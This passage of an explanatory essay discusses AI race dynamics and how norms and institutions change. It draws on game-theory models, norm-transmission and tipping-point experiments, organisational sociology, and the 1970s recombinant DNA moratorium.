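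Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe move raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group, and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker.

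Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses of 338 people, after the data failed to support their original hypotheses. The patterns favour the structure-first account, since a player's situation predicted their behaviour better than their attitude to risk did. But if players copy reckless opponents, they may copy careful ones too.

Companies that can watch each other may not need much trust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when this risk is low and slow down to let safety research keep up when it is high. In between, they may do either, as in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh add that slowing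 down would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society. Convincing an executive of the danger could therefore make a difference in this model, unlike in the Armstrong model.

The two models also differ on the effect of secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's, secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong's, secrecy usually makes the race safer. This is because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too. Real developers release one AI system after another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation.

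Penalties can change the result as well. A participant in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong model, suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Suppose the regulator in the two-team example fines each team in proportion to the precautions it drops. If the fine for dropping all of them were a quarter of the value of winning, both teams would raise their safety from 0.5 to 0.75. If it were half, both would choose complete safety. Customers who leave or staff who resign could penalize a team in a similar way, but a penalty that depends on staff norms may fall on only one company.

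### Whether rivals copy a careful leader

People who defend careful developers reply that a leading developer can start a "race to the top" by setting standards that others copy. Recruits and customers come to expect the leader's precautions, and regulators learn what is feasible. Critch accepts that such races have happened in other industries.

The Armstrong model gives this reply some support if rivals can see the leader's care. The careful team in the earlier example barely reduced the risk because its rival did not know it was being careful. If the team publicly commits to complete safety and the rival believes it, the rival no longer has to cut as many corners to stay ahead, and its best choice of safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, and the careful team still wins one race in three. With five teams, though, the other four still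 compete with each other, so one team's public commitment lowers the risk only from 80% to about 75%.

Developers have copied each other's safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy that matches safeguards to a model's capabilities. OpenAI published one later that year, and Google DeepMind did in 2024. But a policy costs little to publish, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that such voluntary measures work in the long run. Companies also adopted training on human feedback, but they did so because it improved their products. Neither example shows whether rivals would copy a precaution that loses them money, such as a long delay.

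A developer also has to stay near the front for anyone to copy it, which means building frontier models itself. If a third team joins the two in the example and races as hard as they do, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. If it publicly commits to complete safety, the risk stays at about 50%, because the other two are still racing each other. So the newcomer makes the race safer only if it gets the other two to change their behaviour too.

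## Why institutions can outlast the beliefs of their members

Competition cannot be the only thing that stops institutions from following their members' beliefs, because a city water department has no rivals and may still keep practices that few of its staff would defend. Sociologists and philosophers have several explanations for this. These explanations matter to anyone who hopes to change an institution through its members' norms, because members leave, and those who stay may change their minds without changing what they do.

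### Passing a norm to newcomers

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published an experiment on whether a group keeps an arbitrary norm after everyone who started it has gone. They used an illusion called the autokinetic effect, in which a fixed point of light seems to move in a dark room. People can't check their estimates of how far the light seemed to move, so they rely heavily on what others say. Without outside influence, participants put the distance at about 4 inches.

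Jacobs and Campbell planted collaborators among the participants to call out estimates of 15 or 16 inches. In one version, three plants sat with one real participant. After each round, the experimenters replaced one plant with a newcomer until only real participants were left, then kept replacing the longest-serving member. The exaggeration lasted for several rounds after the last plant left, but estimates drifted back towards the natural level because each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people they were learning from. Jacobs and Campbell had expected their strongest version to create a lasting tradition, but using more plants made little clear difference.

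Perhaps the norm was simply too implausible. It called for estimates nearly four times the natural distance and left almost no room for variation. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, repeated the experiment in the 1970s with two looser norms. The plants in some groups gave estimates of 9 to 15 inches, and those in other groups gave 15 to 21. This is how many of the group's estimates stayed within the range that the plants had set:

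| Rounds since the last plant left | Norm of 9–15 inches | Norm of 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 63% |
| 2 | 83% | 28% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% |
| 6 | 37% | 1% |
| 8 | 27% | 2% |

By the fourth round, none of the participants had ever sat with a planted one, yet most estimates in the groups given the milder norm still followed it, while the extreme norm had almost disappeared. Each norm was tested on only two groups, so these results are rough. MacNeil and Sherif concluded that a norm fades faster the further it is from what newcomers would settle on by themselves. Their example was the United States Army, where enlisted men used to address officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). The custom nearly disappeared within a year or so when large numbers of civilians joined the army during the Second World War.

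An arbitrary norm can last much longer if it works as well as the alternatives. In a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, three people who could not communicate each had to choose a number so that the three numbers added up to a target. The experimenters taught each group one of at least 25 possible methods. Groups that started with a complicated method had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation of members. Groups that started with an easy method kept it for all eleven generations, although other methods were just as easy.

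Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, used the moving-light illusion again but varied the setting participants believed they were in. She led some to think they were simply making estimates with another person, others that they belonged to an organisation, and a third group that the person they were learning from held an office in it. She then tested whether participants passed the estimates on to newcomers, kept to them over time, and resisted an attempt to change them. All three tendencies were stronger in more institutional settings, and estimates from an office-holder lasted much better than those from an ordinary individual.

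*High-Fidelity Social Learning* (2026) proposes that people tend to copy members of their own organisation more accurately than they copy outsiders. The organisation may have mattered partly for this reason.

These experiments partly support the structure-first account. A norm that depends on a few persuasive people seems likely to weaken as newcomers replace them, and an office can preserve a practice that no newcomer would have invented. But an experimenter created Zucker's office with a few words, and it carried no salary or power to punish anyone. It worked because participants already had ideas about how people in organisations should treat an office-holder, and those ideas are norms too. The experiments suggest that a new norm will last longer if newcomers can see the reason for it, or if it becomes part of somebody's job.

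None of the participants had much at stake, though. MacNeil and Sherif warned that people's attitudes on matters they care about, such as politics and religion, can persist for generations even when they no longer suit the circumstances.

Sociologists also disagree about how much an institution needs its members' convictions. Zucker (1987) defined an institutional practice as a rule-like one that belongs to a formal structure rather than to particular people. Under an older definition, a practice becomes institutional when people value it beyond its practical use. *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory* (Scott, 1987) traces this definition to Philip Selznick. An institution in Selznick's sense is at risk if its members stop caring about it, while one in Zucker's sense may be little affected.

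### Policies that leave the work alone

An organisation can officially accept a new belief without changing what it does. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations create many of their departments, job titles and policies because the public, the courts and funders expect any proper organisation to have them. Meeting these expectations brings money and support whether or not it helps with the work.

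Meeting outside expectations often gets in the way of an organisation's work. A bus company must serve the required routes even if the buses are empty, and a school must teach a government curriculum that may not suit its pupils. The expectations may also contradict each other. An organisation could refuse to meet them, but it would lose support. It could admit that its policies don't fit its work, or promise to reform, but either would amount to confessing that something is wrong.

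Meyer and Rowan thought organisations usually avoid this choice by decoupling, keeping the policy without making daily work follow it. Managers leave difficult decisions to professionals, state goals vaguely and collect little information about results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore data on how many patients they cure. Managers also inspect work as little as possible, partly because an inspector might find the gap between policy and practice, and partly because inspecting people implies that they can't be trusted. Outsiders often go along with this.

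Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Staff may sincerely support the policy, assume that their colleagues are following it, and work hard to keep the organization running. Decoupling is therefore difficult to correct by persuading staff, because they may already agree with the policy.

Customers can limit decoupling when they can judge the product. They can inspect a car, for example, and a government can ban a dangerous one. Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling in schools, research units and government agencies, whose results are hard to judge. They supported their argument with examples but did not measure how often organisations decouple.

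### Copying other organisations, and surviving by routine

Members who want to change a practice may find that every similar organisation does the same thing. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in one field become alike. Governments and large funders put pressure on all of them. When managers are unsure what works, they copy organisations that appear successful. And professionals who trained at the same universities take the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

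Professional training can bring members' beliefs into an organisation, but those beliefs come from the profession, and a single employer can't easily change them. When organisations respond to outside pressure or copy one another, managers may adopt a practice that none of them thinks is good, because they would otherwise have to explain its absence. DiMaggio and Powell suggested that the first organisations to adopt a practice may do so because it helps, while later ones adopt it to look respectable. The spread of a policy through an industry is therefore weak evidence that people in the industry believe in it.

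Schneiberg and Clemens describe this kind of theory as reversing the usual direction of explanation. It explains an organisation by its surroundings rather than by adding up what individuals do. Such an explanation is hard to test because ten organisations that copied each other may look just like ten whose managers independently reached the same conclusion.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed in 1984 that long-lived organisations are mostly hard to change because flexible ones tend not to survive. Customers and investors favour organisations that do the same thing reliably and can account for what they did. To be reliable, an organisation needs its staff to repeat the same routines, and those routines are hard to replace. An organisation that changes its basic goals, technology or lines of authority has to learn new routines, and it may fail while learning them, even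 if they are better.

Such an organisation can stay the same even if nobody in it opposes reform. Its leaders might badly want reform but be right to fear attempting it. Hannan and Freeman's argument applies mainly to these central features, though, and they expected organisations to change peripheral ones more easily.

### Rules that people keep without believing in them

People may also uphold a rule that they privately reject. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Hiding an opinion is uncomfortable, but people who voice one can lose friends, a promotion or, in a dictatorship, their freedom. Speaking out usually becomes less risky as more people do it, so each person has a threshold for how many others must openly oppose the rule before they will too.

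Suppose all ten members of a committee privately oppose a rule. One will say so whatever the others do. Two will speak once they have heard two opponents, another needs to hear three, another four, and so on up to a member who waits for all nine colleagues. Only the first member speaks, so the rule survives even though nobody supports it. If one of the two who were waiting for a second opponent becomes slightly bolder and needs to hear only one, she speaks, then the other does, and eventually everyone else does too, although nobody has changed their mind about the rule.

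Kuran used this idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed secure until 1989 and then collapsed within months. Experiments on tipping points have since tested similar cascades. The theory is much better at explaining such a collapse afterwards than at predicting it, because a prediction would require knowing the views that people are hiding. Kuran himself expected revolutions to keep surprising people.

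Honesty would be enough to end the rule in Kuran's committee, but not the institutions that Francesco Guala describes in *Understanding Institutions* (2016). He calls them rules in equilibrium because nobody gains by breaking them alone.

One of his examples concerns two groups of herders who might graze the same land. If both graze it, they fight and each gets nothing. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If neither does, both get 1. Each group wants to graze only if the other stays away, so they need some way to decide which one grazes. A dry river bed between them can settle this if each group grazes only on its own side. A group that crosses the bed gets 0 instead of 1, and a group that stays off its own land gets 1 instead of 2, so neither has a reason to break the rule.

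The herders don't have to think the border is fair to respect it. The southern group may be sure that the northern pasture was stolen from its grandparents, and the northern group may even agree, but crossing would still start a fight. Their behaviour would change if they believed the other group was about to stop using its land. This kind of institution can survive after its members stop believing it is good, but only while they expect each other to keep following it.

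English spelling probably survives for the same reason. MacNeil and Sherif trace much of it to Norman-French scribes who wrote English words by French conventions. Few people would choose it today, but a writer who switches to a better system on their own becomes harder to read.

### Whether structures are more than what people do

Philosophers have argued over whether explanations like these leave individuals with anything useful to change. Sally Haslanger defends structural explanation, which explains what people do by their place in a set of social relations. She developed it partly in response to explanations of inequality that focus on biased individuals.

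She gives the example of Larry and Lisa, a couple of equal ability who have a baby. They can't afford childcare, and employers tend to pay women less than men. If Larry earns $60,000 and Lisa earns $50,000, the family loses $10,000 less if she stays home. They might choose this even if neither of them believes that women belong at home, and another couple in their position would probably do the same, whatever their beliefs about the sexes. Lisa then misses several years of experience, so she earns less when she returns. Many such decisions help keep women's average pay low, so later couples face the same choice.

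Haslanger concludes that an explanation based on Larry and Lisa's attitudes leaves out what the couple has in common with thousands of others. Their budget would be the same even if neither of them had any bias.

Alex Madva, Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly reply that structures consist of what individuals do. An employer decides to pay the low wage. Childcare is expensive partly because legislators have not paid for it and voters have not made them. Relatives who find a stay-at-home father slightly embarrassing add to the pressure. Anyone who wants to change the structure has to get some of these people to act differently, and campaigners need a reason to care. In *A Plea for Anti-Anti-Individualism* (2016), Madva argued that critics who dismiss individual change overlook how much structural reform depends on it. The three philosophers have since made similar arguments about climate change,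 where people often treat personal conduct and government policy as rival solutions.

A defender of structural explanation can accept all this. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that although a wooden peg consists only of atoms, its square shape is a much better explanation of why it won't fit a round hole than a list of its atoms would be. Likewise, Larry and Lisa would face the same choice if different employers had set the same wages for different reasons.

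Neither side thinks that Larry and Lisa can fix the problem by thinking differently, or denies that legislators could pay for childcare. They differ over where to put the effort. Haslanger's approach favours changing wages and childcare directly, while Madva, Brownstein and Kelly think that changing many people's attitudes can help bring about those reforms. Which approach works better probably varies by case, and philosophical argument alone can't settle it.

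### What happened when organisations learned something new

City governments offer a good test of how far knowledge changes an institution's routines. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that departments in 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a cheap change to the city's messages to the public, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid traffic fine. These changes were unusually easy to adopt, because the departments had helped to design the messages, had cleared any legal and political obstacles in advance, and received a short report on the results.

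The cities went on to use the tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. How well it had worked made surprisingly little difference:

| Comparison | Share of trials adopted |
|---|---|
| The message clearly worked / seemed to backfire | 30% / 25% |
| Its effect was in the largest third / smallest third | 38% / 17% |
| The city's contact for the trial still worked there / had left | 33% / 19% |
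| The trial reworded an existing message / created a new one | 67% / 12% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but the 55-percentage-point gap in the last row is far too large for that. A department that already sent a letter had staff and a schedule for it, so it could adopt the result by changing some words. For a new message, somebody had to set up a process. After trials of new messages, the cities that didn't adopt them sent nothing, rather than going back to an older wording.

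DellaVigna and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. Postage wasn't the main problem, since the pattern was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. The gap also appeared between trials within the same city, so it wasn't simply that better-run cities had more existing messages. But the researchers didn't randomize which messages already existed, so some unmeasured difference may account for part of the gap. Before seeing the results, 118 researchers, officials and others predicted the size of the gap, and their average prediction was only 11 points.

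Ignorance of the results doesn't seem to have been the obstacle either. City staff mentioned the results years later in 15 cases, and remembered them correctly in 14. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would most help them adopt a successful message, they ranked priority from decision-makers above money, logistical help and training. They put stronger evidence and simple reminders last. Adopting every effective message would have improved the outcomes the cities cared about by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the cities achieved only about a third of that.

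These were small reforms that hardly anyone opposed, so we can't infer from them how institutions treat evidence that threatens powerful people. But they show that knowledge and agreement may not be enough to bring about change, even when nobody opposes it. The employees' answer still allows for individual influence, since a single senior official can set a department's priorities.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared diversity programmes that try to change managers' minds with ones that make somebody responsible for results. They examined which programmes led to more white women, black women and black men in management at 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Their data came from employers' yearly workforce reports to the federal government and a survey of when each workplace had introduced seven kinds of programme.

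Training managers about bias and grading them on diversity in their performance reviews did not raise those numbers. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when an employer wrote an affirmative action plan with yearly goals, set up a diversity committee or appointed diversity staff. White women gained most and black men least. Training, reviews, mentoring and networking also worked better in workplaces where someone was responsible for the results.

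Kalev and colleagues explain this by decoupling, the separation of an organization's formal goals from its daily practice. If all managers share responsibility for diversity but it is no one's main job, those who also have to meet production targets neglect it. A person or committee responsible for diversity regularly checks the figures and can ask managers about them. In laboratory experiments, people also show less bias in assigning jobs when they know that someone will review their decisions. Goals can help even when they are unrealistic. Kalev and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,091 federal contractors in which hiring goals had positive effects, though virtually no employer met them.

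The study recorded who became a manager but didn't measure what managers believed. The training may have left their biases intact, or it may have reduced them without affecting promotions. Only the second result would show that structure prevailed over belief. The data also combine all managers above first-line supervisors, so they don't show whether anyone reached the executive ranks. And employers chose their own programmes, so those that appointed diversity staff may already have been more serious about diversity.

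Many employers created posts responsible for affirmative action because of federal contracting rules rather than conviction. Large military contractors created the first ones after President Kennedy's affirmative action order of 1961. In 1971 a federal office ordered contractors to write yearly plans, and its rules require the staff member in charge to have authority and access to top management. People who cared about discrimination had written their concern into the conditions of government contracts, so it could influence managers who did not share it.

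### What would change an institution

The remedy depends on which of these mechanisms is at work. Where an organisation has decoupled its policy from its practice, winning more support for the policy will do little. Somebody has to examine the work and publish what they find, with enough independence to continue when the results are embarrassing. Kalev and colleagues' findings suggest that an insider can do some of this if the job comes with authority.

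If organisations copy one another, a reformer can try to influence the one the others admire, or the funder or regulator they all depend on. People who can't influence any of these can still try to change what their profession teaches, though the students may take a long time to reach senior posts.

Hannan and Freeman's theory gives less reason to expect success in remaking the core of an old organisation. It may be easier to found a new one or to change what customers and investors reward. For smaller reforms, the city trials suggest that it helps to fit the new practice into a routine staff already carry out. A department that already sends a monthly letter will probably adopt an improved version, but it may never start sending an additional letter.

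Members who hide their opinions of a rule need a safe way to reveal them, such as a secret ballot or an anonymous survey with published results. This can backfire if the reformers have misjudged their colleagues, because a survey that finds real support for the rule will discourage the few people who were ready to oppose it.

Haslanger would change the constraints, so that Larry and Lisa could afford childcare and would earn the same. Madva, Brownstein and Kelly would add that somebody has to persuade the voters, employers and legislators who can make those changes, and that these people's attitudes may matter a great deal even if the couple's matter little.

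To change a rule of Guala's kind, people need a reason to expect everyone else to switch at the same time. An authority can sometimes provide one by announcing a date. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. The government moved traffic to the right anyway on 3 September 1967, and drivers who had voted against the change complied because staying on the left would have meant driving into oncoming traffic.

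## The case that norms work once they become shared expectations or rules

Swedish drivers who had voted to stay on the left still switched to the right in 1967 because they expected everyone else to. The middle position on AI applies similar reasoning to developers. Its supporters accept that an executive who privately worries about a new model will probably release it anyway if a rival is about to release one. But they think enough private worry can change what executives expect of each other, and that a regulator, funder or industry body can then turn the new expectation into a rule.

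Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, made a similar argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They asked why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't usually race each other to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures seem weaker for AI developers, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Each developer may therefore take less care than all of them would prefer.

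### How costly a norm has to be

An invented example shows when a norm could change this. Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or fast with their next model. They earn 6 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are fast. If only one is fast, it earns 8 and the careful one earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer earns more by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and earn 4.

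Now suppose that staff at both companies share a safety norm, and that breaking it costs a developer an amount *k* in resignations, failed hires and slower work. Each developer then earns:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 6 | 0 |
| Go fast | 8 − *k* | 4 − *k* |

If *k* is below 2, going fast still gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, and the norm only lowers both developers' payoffs. If *k* is between 2 and 4, each developer does best by copying its rival, so they are now in an assurance game. If *k* is above 4, being careful gives the higher payoff even against a fast rival.

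In the middle range, a developer's choice depends on *p*, the probability that its rival will be careful. Being careful earns 6*p* on average. Going fast earns (8 − *k*)*p* + (4 − *k*)(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 4*p* + 4 − *k*. Being careful is therefore better if

*p > (4 − k) / 2*

At *k* = 3, a developer will be careful if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will be too. It has to be more than 75% sure at *k* = 2.5, but only more than 25% sure at *k* = 3.5, so a stronger norm reduces the trust that developers need. Below *k* = 2, a developer would take the market even if it knew its rival would be careful.

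The norm also has to hold at both companies. Suppose worried staff at only one developer impose a penalty of 3 for going fast. The rival still does best by going fast, so the first developer earns nothing if it is careful and 1 if it goes fast. It goes fast, and its staff have reduced its payoff by 3 without making anyone safer. If they raise the penalty above 4, their employer becomes careful and the rival earns 8.

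Staff may also forgive an employer for going fast when its rivals do the same, as Bicchieri's account of norms would suggest. Suppose staff disapproval lowers the payoff from going fast by 3 if the rival is careful, but does not lower it if the rival is also fast. Being careful is then worthwhile only if the developer is more than 80% sure that its rival will be careful, instead of 50%. Such a norm never makes it worthwhile to be careful against a rival that is certain to race, however strongly staff feel.

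Askell and colleagues generalize this calculation to any payoffs. They conclude that a developer has more reason to be careful if it trusts its rivals more, gains more when everyone is careful, loses more when nobody is, loses less by being careful alone, or gains less by exploiting a careful rival. People outside the companies can affect several of these factors. For example, suppose *k* is 2.5 and some customers stay with a careful developer even when its rival races ahead, so that it earns 1 instead of nothing. The confidence it needs then falls from 75% to 50%.

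Trust between developers is harder to secure than customers. Askell and colleagues suggest that developers correct false beliefs about each other, do safety research together and let outsiders see more of their work. A developer that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, but distrust can spread in the same way. They also admit that real companies can differ in how careful they are and may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Competition law also limits what rivals can agree to.

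Two American industries show how much enforcement can matter. Chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Askell and colleagues write that the nuclear scheme is generally considered more successful, and suggest this may be because it has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful penalties. But nuclear companies also had a stronger shared interest in safety. They founded their institute in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, when each had reason to fear that another company's accident would ruin them all.

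### How many people have to change first

Even a norm that would work if everyone followed it needs some people to adopt it before others do. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that people can share reasons to change without expecting each other to change, and that changing early often puts people at a disadvantage.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this problem with a threshold model. As in Kuran's committee of ten, each person joins in once a certain share of the group has done so, and that share differs from person to person. Granovetter stressed that two groups with almost the same preferences can end up behaving in opposite ways, so a group's behaviour is poor evidence of what its members want.

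*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a determined minority can change a group's convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both people typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then planted participants who kept using a different one.

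In five groups the plants made up at most 21% of the total, and all five kept the old name. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the real participants in these groups were using the new name. In the other five groups the plants made up 25% to 31%, and in each one most of the real participants switched. In one case, adding a single plant made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Participants in their experiment had no reason to prefer the old name except that others used it. When they gave the simulated people in their mathematical model a bias towards the old convention, the minority had to be only slightly larger to overturn it. But the planted minority in the experiment never gave up, while an engineer who keeps objecting alone may eventually stop or leave.

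In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020 working paper, published in final form in 2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler studied groups in which change had to come from ordinary members. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, everyone chose blue or green and met a random partner. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue. Over the rounds, more and more people earned more by choosing green, until everyone would have been better off if the whole group switched. Anyone whose choice differed from their partner's paid a penalty, which was largest when few others in the group had chosen the same colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

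The researchers calculated a tipping threshold for each version of the game. This is the share of the group that has to switch before it pays to follow, even for someone who thinks their own choice will influence nobody. If *b* is the benefit of choosing the colour you prefer and *p* is now the maximum penalty, the threshold is

*0.5 − 0.5 × b / p*

People who think their example will bring the change forward may switch sooner. With a threshold of 43%, the formula for individuals implies that somebody will go first only if they expect this to speed up the change by about six rounds. With a threshold of 30%, one and a half rounds are enough. The researchers predicted that groups would nearly always switch if the threshold was below 35%, and that the chance would fall quickly to zero above it. They ran nine versions with six groups each:

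| What the researchers changed | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants chose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest to switch | 43% | 3 of 6 |
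| Information on what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| A poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The poll is the best evidence here for the middle position. It did not change what anyone earned, and participants already knew how quickly preferences were shifting. It mostly gave them a reason to expect that others would now act on those preferences, and five groups switched, compared with none in the baseline. Andreoni and colleagues' later column, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, reports that ten of the twelve groups in the last two rows switched, rather than the nine in the working paper. Six groups per version is a small sample.

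In the baseline, Andreoni and colleagues found that the share choosing green never rose above 20%, even when nearly everyone preferred it. Participants who could choose the penalty set it too high. Those who still preferred blue raised it to deter the others, and many who preferred green raised it to avoid a costly transition. People were especially likely to raise it after paying heavy penalties themselves. Faster news also discouraged the first people to switch, who learned sooner that hardly anyone was following.

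Rewards for leaders produced a few pioneers in every group, but half the groups still failed to switch, because the rewards didn't help people who were slightly less willing to go first. Similarly, a prize for an AI researcher who resigns in protest doesn't make resigning easier for a colleague with a mortgage. Even in the groups that switched, most of the pioneers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

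Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed simulations and empirical studies in which a minority's norm spread to a majority. The average tipping point was 24% in the simulations and 27% in the empirical studies, but tipping was possible at anything from 10% to 43%. These averages don't measure how likely a new group is to tip at all. Everall and colleagues also recommend working through close communities and people with moderate preferences rather than relying on the best-connected individuals. Grace's idea of convincing ten laboratory leaders could still work, because leaders can give orders as well as set an example.

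None of these numbers transfers easily to AI. A quarter of a developer's staff could be more than a thousand people, while a quarter of the few frontier developers could be one company. A more basic difference is that people in both experiments lost money when they failed to match their partners, so nobody gained by being the last to keep the old habit, whereas a developer that races while the others are careful may gain a great deal. In the invented example, developers have a tipping point only if *k* is between 2 and 4. Below 2, the last developer will race even if all the others have become careful.

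The experiments therefore apply better to staff than to companies. Engineers who privately want more caution may keep quiet because their colleagues do, and a poll could free them from this, as it did the students. Companies first need a reason to prefer matching a careful rival to beating it. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) reports a similar condition for green behaviour, which is more likely to spread when it requires little sacrifice and less likely when it requires a lot or when most people care only about themselves.

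### Turning an expectation into a rule

An expectation can become a rule without government action. Within about two months of ChatGPT's release, *Science* and the *Nature* journals barred authors from listing it as a co-author, and other journals adopted similar policies. These publishers couldn't stop anyone from using ChatGPT, but researchers who want to publish in their journals have to follow their rules.

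Norms can also form without anyone directing them, as people copy those they deal with. Several practices may compete for a long time before one suddenly takes over, and that one may not be the best. AI developers could all come to expect each other to publish a safety test because a published test is easy to see, even if a less visible precaution would prevent more harm.

Governments can choose a rule deliberately, but they can choose badly if they act before they understand a technology. In 1865 Britain limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament kept the speed limits for 31 years.

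A rule may also need support from an existing norm. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, model a society in which the government rarely sees people breaking the law and relies on others to report them. Each person chooses how much of a harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, to engage in and then meets a random partner. People have their own preferred level, but they suffer if their partner's behaviour is very different from theirs and when others behave badly. The law sets a maximum, and anyone reported for exceeding it pays a fine and must reduce the behaviour to the legal maximum.

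People who obey the law have good reason to report a partner who breaks it. In the basic model, people who break it themselves cannot report anyone, because the authorities might examine them too. If the law bans what most people do, many will break it and few will be able to report them, which makes breaking it safer and leads more people to do so. A stricter law can therefore make the obedient minority behave better while increasing the number of law-breakers. In Stanford News (2014), Jackson gave the example of laws against duelling, which backfired because they conflicted too strongly with existing norms.

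Reporting could decide whether a rule for AI developers works. Suppose a law fines a developer 5, in the units of the earlier example, for going fast, and staff norms add no other cost. The regulator discovers 10% of violations by itself, and staff report some of the rest:

| Share of the rest that staff report | Violations the regulator learns of | Expected fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 4.1 | Both developers are careful |
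| 30% | 37% | 1.85 | Both go fast |

The same law can succeed at a company where staff report violations and fail at one where they don't. The norm only has to be strong enough to make staff report violations, even if it isn't strong enough to make them resign. A fine can also apply to every developer in the country, whereas resignations at one company directly affect only that company.

Acemoglu and Jackson expect reporting to be less effective when law-breakers mostly deal with each other, as smugglers do. An AI developer could end up in a similar position if its cautious employees leave and it replaces them with people who see nothing to report. Worried staff therefore have a reason to stay even if they never win an argument with management.

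Lawmakers can avoid some of the trouble by tightening a law gradually. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a mild law that most people already obey keeps the number of people who might report violations high. It also shifts what the next generation regards as normal, so the government can then go further. Their column *Social norms and enforcement laws* gives the example of smoking bans, which began in public places such as restaurants and cinemas, then extended to shared and private offices, and changed people's norms in the process. For AI, this would mean starting with tests that most developers already run and adding stricter requirements later. This might take years, and the developers most worried about AI think there may be little time left.

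The model is theoretical, and its examples don't test it. Acemoglu and Jackson note that Greeks evaded 30% of their taxes in 2011 and the British only 7%, but the two countries differ in much more than their willingness to report evaders. Acemoglu and Jackson's account of American civil rights law also shows that a law can change norms even when it conflicts sharply with them. Racial discrimination was common in the South in the late 1950s, but the federal government enforced laws against it anyway, and the norms changed. Gradual change may matter most when a government can't or won't enforce a law without local help.

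### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

Molecular biologists in the 1970s turned a private worry into a shared expectation and then a rule. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until they understood the dangers. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

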